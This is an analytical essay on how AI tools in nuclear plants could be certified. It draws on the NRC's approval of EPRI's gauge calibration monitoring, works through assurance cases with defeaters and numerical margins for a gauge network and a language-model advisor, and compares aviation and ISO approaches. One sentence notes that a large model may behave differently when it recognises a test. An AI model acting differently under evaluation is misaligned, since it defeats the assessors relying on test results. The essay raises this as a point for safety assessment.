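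NRC staff found four weaknesses in the method. The software checks a gauge only at the plant's current operating pressure, not at the pressure that trips the reactor. It compares the gauge with a calculated estimate, which is less accurate than test equipment and can't be traced to national standards. Technicians also inspect the gauge less often. EPRI replied that the NRC should judge the method as a whole, because the software monitors gauges far more often than a technician does. EPRI also had data from about 6,700 calibrations at 18 plants, which showed that gauges drifted at random and that redundant gauges did not tend to drift together.

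The method was worse than manual calibration in some respects, but the staff accepted it on 14 conditions because plants could quantify the extra errors and allow for them. None of the conditions requires anyone to explain how the software arrives at an estimate. The staff reviewed neither of the two algorithms EPRI described and left the choice to each plant. However, according to the later technical review, reviewers of a plant's application have to understand the details of the technique the plant uses.

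Coble, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2012) listed the research gaps that still kept the approach out of US plants twelve years after its approval, including how to quantify its uncertainty and set acceptance limits. Sizewell B in Britain did use calibration monitoring, and its gauges stayed within tolerance for eight years or longer, according to *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension in Nuclear*. An engineer quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *The Sizewell B experience* says the regulator's main concern was what uncertainties the process adds and whether the plant can quantify them. The NRC's concern was much the same.

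### The parts of a regime

The 14 conditions already cover most of what a certification regime would need.

| Part | What the NRC required for gauge monitoring | What AI would need in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use and operating domain | Leave out gauges that normally sit at the top or bottom of their range, unless the plant can justify them | A separate program that rejects inputs outside the domain |
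| Graded evidence | 95% confidence that drift stays within the allowance behind the trip setting | Stricter or looser demands according to consequence and autonomy |
| Assurance case | A plant-specific submission that answers each applicable condition | A written list of reasons for doubt, with answers |
| Independent assessment | Review by NRC staff, and verification under the plant's quality programme | Test data that the developer has never seen |
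| Change control | Configuration control of the software and algorithm | Control of weights and training data, and a fixed set of tests after retraining |
| Monitoring in service | A test of all functions with signals of known accuracy before each scheduled check, which EPRI planned for every quarter | Checks for drift in the data the network receives |
| Incident reporting | No condition of its own | Reports from every plant that uses the same model |
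| Withdrawal | A deviation beyond which the plant must declare the gauge inoperable | A limit for switching off the AI, and a tested way to work without it |

A certification regime could use the three regulators' four-region chart to grade the evidence it requires. For a document search tool in region one, a plant might need only a register entry, a log and a named person responsible for the tool. An advisory tool in region three, whose errors can affect safety equipment, would need a full assurance case and outside assessment. In region four, most of the evidence would concern the conventional system that contains the AI's failures.

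According to Nuclear News, participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's mock safety case for AI monitoring wanted independent checks of the data and tight boundaries that keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on. They considered explainability important for every use but not enough by itself where the safety consequences are higher. For those uses, they suggested using a rule-based program or a physics model to corroborate the AI's output.

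### An assurance case for a gauge-checking network

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method sets strict rules for writing a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this gauge is within 2 bar of the true pressure". An argument explains why several smaller claims together establish a larger one, and evidence supports the smallest claims. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, argument or piece of evidence. Developers have to search for defeaters, record them, and either answer each one or state that they accept the remaining risk.

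Evidence counts for more if it would be unlikely to turn up when the claim is false. Assessors can express this as a ratio:

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose 95% of sound networks pass a supplier's standard test, but so do 60% of unsound ones. A sound network is then only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unsound one, so a pass raises an assessor's confidence that a network is sound from 50% to just 61%. If the test instead used hidden faults, and 95% of sound networks but only 5% of unsound ones passed, a sound network would be 19 times as likely to pass, and a pass would raise that confidence from 50% to 95%.

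In the earlier pressure example, the vessel is safe if the reactor trips before 170 bar, and the trip setting is 168 bar because gauges may read up to 2 bar low. Let a network decide which gauges need recalibrating. The top claim is that no gauge reads more than 2 bar low at the trip setting without the plant finding out at its next quarterly check. For simplicity, treat the whole 2 bar as an allowance for drift. Say the network's estimate is within 0.5 bar of the true pressure, and a gauge may have drifted 0.4 bar further at 168 bar than at the normal 155 bar. The plant can then accept a difference between gauge and estimate of up to

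2 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 bar.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The estimate is within 0.5 bar of the true pressure | Errors on plant data the network has not seen | The gauges had already drifted when they supplied the training data | Train on data recorded soon after calibration |
| 2. A drifting gauge departs from its estimate | Tests with artificial drift added to recorded signals | The estimate follows the gauge, because the gauge is one of its inputs | Measure how far it follows and tighten the limit |
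| 3. Drift at 155 bar indicates drift at 168 bar | EPRI's calibration data | EPRI did not study this type of gauge | Use the plant's own calibration records |
| 4. The gauges do not all drift together | Calibration of one gauge each outage | A technician uses a faulty reference | Add the pressuriser's temperature, which depends on pressure, as an input |
| 5. The software cannot disturb the protection system | Isolators that let signals out but not in | Someone later connects the two | Require approval for every new connection |
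| 6. The plant runs the version that assessors examined | A fingerprint of the weights, and the test before each check | Retraining after a gauge replacement | Repeat the tests for claims 1 and 2 |

The second defeater is easy to overlook and can invalidate the whole case. If the estimate follows 40% of a gauge's drift, a drift of 2.67 bar produces a difference of only 1.6 bar between the gauge and the estimate, and an error of 0.5 bar in the estimate can reduce that to the permitted 1.1. With the extra 0.4 bar at the trip setting, the gauge could read about 3.1 bar low without a warning. The reactor would then trip only at 171 bar, above the safe limit. To restore the original margin, the plant would have to reduce the permitted difference to about 0.46 bar.

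That limit is smaller than the network's own possible error, so it would sometimes flag good gauges. Each false flag would lead to an unnecessary calibration, but plants used to calibrate every gauge anyway. The case works largely because the network's mistakes mostly have minor consequences, technicians regularly compare it with a reliable reference, and the plant can return to the old routine if the network fails altogether.

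In 6,700 calibrations, EPRI found no gauge stuck at a plausible reading, a failure the software could miss. If the calibrations were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,200 at 95% confidence. An assessor could openly accept that risk because the trip needs only two of the four gauges.

### The same case for a language model

If the network were instead a language model that reads plant data during a disturbance and recommends one of the approved procedures, the top claim would be that crews who use it choose the right procedure in time at least as often as crews who don't.

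The developers can support the last two claims in the table fairly well. A plant that holds the weights can verify which version it is running, and the model needs no connection to the controls. But isolation protects less than it did before, because the model can still affect the equipment if an operator acts on its advice.

The other four claims lack the evidence that the gauge network had:

- **The advice is right.** No instrument shows which procedure was correct. Specialists can judge simulated events, but showing with 95% confidence that the model fails at most once in 1,000 would take nearly 3,000 of them without a failure.
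- **Wrong advice becomes visible.** The gauge network compares two numbers. Here a member of the crew has to notice the error, and nobody has measured how often nuclear crews would.
- **Performance in tests indicates performance in a rare accident.** There is no counterpart to EPRI's 6,700 calibrations, and a large model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
- **Plants do not fail together.** Plants that share a model also share its mistakes, and a yearly calibration of one copy would not reveal them.

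A good average could hide the harm an assistant does in rare accidents. Suppose unaided crews choose correctly in 98% of ordinary disturbances. With a model that is right in 99% of them, crews choose correctly in 99.5% of the cases where the model is right and in half of those where it is wrong, which raises their overall rate to 99%. In a rare accident, where a wrong choice is most dangerous, unaided crews might choose correctly 95% of the time while the model is right only 80% of the time. If the model's advice affects crews' choices as it did before, using it lowers their rate to about 90%.

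A developer could still make a weaker claim, such as that the assistant finds the relevant page faster and that the crew always reads the page before acting. Simulator trials could support this claim with far fewer events, but the certification would then cover the assistant only as a search tool.

### Keeping the case up to date

Both cases can go out of date when someone retrains the model or replaces a gauge. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a case that changes with the system. Formal proofs support its claims at the design stage. In operation, monitors would reopen a claim if one of its assumptions failed or confidence in it fell below a set level. After an update, labels in the case would show which claims need new evidence and how much work that would take.

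Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design stage, for an imaginary robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A simple controller slows the robot at one radiation threshold and stops it at a second. They used one verifier to prove that this controller, which has 209 states, never gets stuck and always responds the same way to the same inputs. A second program, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its patrol. Whenever an engineer saves a changed property, the team's plug-in reruns PRISM and rewrites the matching part of the assurance case.

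The study shows that proofs can be added to an assurance case automatically, which saves copying by hand, a source of mistakes. But the robot has no learned component, and the monitors and the handling of updates are left to future work. Whether this would work for AI or for a system in service is still an open question.

The published model also shows an error that such automation would pass on. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slow mode. In PRISM's notation it reads

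P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

which requires every patrol to meet warning-level radiation at some point and be in the slow mode at the time. By the model's own probabilities, about two patrols in three never meet raised radiation, so the property is false however well the controller works. Another property is meant to show that operators never give commands outside normal mode. It relies on a variable that records any command and never resets, so a permitted command followed by a radiation warning would violate it. The plug-in can keep a case consistent with its proofs, but someone still has to check that each formula matches the sentence beside it.

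### Aviation and general industry

Aviation regulators have gone further in writing down a process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second, fuller version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024, and in November 2025 it proposed formal specifications based on that work. The guidance covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (level 2), but not AI that acts largely by itself (level 3). Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training data represent them, keep the test data separate, and verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

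Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983 or ED-324, for the development process. It was still in draft when EASA made its proposal.

Nuclear regulators could adopt most of EASA's requirements for data and operating conditions with little change. The check after a trained model is converted for deployment would also resemble the work at Sizewell B, where analysts compared the code in the memory chips with the source code.

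Aviation's way of gathering experience doesn't carry over so easily. Airlines fly thousands of aircraft of the same type, which provide millions of hours of comparable service a year. A gauge network has to learn from one plant's own instruments, so each plant would have a new model with no service record. Responsibility also differs, since an aircraft manufacturer answers to EASA for its design, whereas the nuclear operator holds the licence and an AI vendor may have no direct duty to the regulator.

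ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, takes a more general approach. It separates AI that is part of a safety function, AI that helps to develop one, AI outside the function that can still affect it, and AI that cannot affect it. The gauge network belongs to the third group, as does the software that chose which turbine maintenance to cut.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but developers can identify other methods that provide the missing assurance. For class III, nobody has identified such methods. A small gauge network would probably be class II, and a large language model advising operators class III. ISO and the IEC are preparing a specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

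### Rules, guidance, standards or an observatory

New regulations would bind everyone, but the NRC's working group put them among its least preferred options. One difficulty is AI's pace. FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use* quotes the three regulators describing that pace as "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical way of making changes.

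Gauge monitoring is a good precedent for industry-led standards, where EPRI did the research and the NRC added conditions. The weakness now is that, as Dennis told Nextgov in 2025, there were not many consensus standards for AI. Participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise recommended a new group to write technical guidance, including expected levels of uncertainty and ways to validate a model.

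Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, want more than technical guidance and propose a global observatory that would look for early signs of trouble. At a minimum, they want people to declare their use of AI in every part of nuclear work. They argue that decisions made long before an accident can contribute to it, as the height of the sea wall did at Fukushima. They also warn that people who promote a technology can come to control its regulator, so the observatory would need its own experts.

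Declaring every use of AI would probably make the important uses hard to find, since the declarations would include students who ask a chatbot to tidy a paragraph. A shared record of AI errors at plants would be more useful. If an error occurs about once in 50 years of reactor operation, one reactor may run for decades without it, but it would occur about twice a year across the 94 US reactors. The observatory could collect reports of such errors but could not require anyone to send them.

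Guidance under existing rules looks sufficient for most parts of the regime, because a plant that wants credit for an AI system has a strong reason to follow it. The exception is incident reporting, where a vendor gains nothing by reporting a fault in an assistant that performs no safety function, and voluntary guidance does not change that. Either a short rule or a licence condition requiring plants to put a reporting duty in their vendor contracts would fix this without a complete set of AI regulations.

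### Who would do the assessing, and how fast?

Independent assessment needs people who understand both reactors and machine learning. The NRC has been losing experienced staff, and the proposed federal budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop. Commissioner Crowell told Congress that the remaining staff would eventually "be asked to do more than they have ability". The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that in November the NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who review its safety decisions. In England, the Environment Agency, which regulates the environmental effects of nuclear sites, said that finding enough nuclear expertise would be critical to its reforms, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement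 reforms* (2026).

Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. Reviewing a single gauge-monitoring method took at least that long, and probably longer. EPRI submitted its detailed report on the method in 1998 and received the evaluation in late July 2000.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, sees no conflict between speed and safety. He wants to "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, though he acknowledges that the reforms' success will depend on how well the NRC carries them out. Mike Finnerty, who heads the ONR, argues that a regulator can be both quick and strict if it concentrates on what matters most. The gauge case partly supports them. Recalibrating gauges that were nearly all in good order took time and caused radiation exposure,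 and dropping most of that work need not have made plants less safe.

Senators at the May hearing worried about skipped steps. The NRC has a new fast route for reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have tested, and critics fear it could weaken independent civilian review. These concerns apply to AI because a reviewer with a deadline and too few colleagues will find it easier to accept an unanswered defeater than to reject an entire reactor over one component. A review can also look complete when nobody on the team knows enough about machine learning to notice a missing defeater.

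Speed and safety are compatible when the evidence exists before the 18 months begin. A vendor could have its method evaluated in advance, as EPRI did, and reactor applicants could then cite the result. Some evidence can't be gathered that early. For example, a gauge network for a new type of reactor has to be trained on readings from that reactor's own gauges, and there are no readings until the reactor runs.

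The regime could deal with this by approving the AI in stages. The plant would start with conventional calibration while the network runs alongside with no effect on decisions, and after a full fuel cycle an assessor would compare the two. A British trial in which regulators and companies worked through mock safety cases also recommended phasing in AI, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. The reactor could then be licensed before the AI is approved, so the AI's assessors would not have to work to the reactor's deadline.
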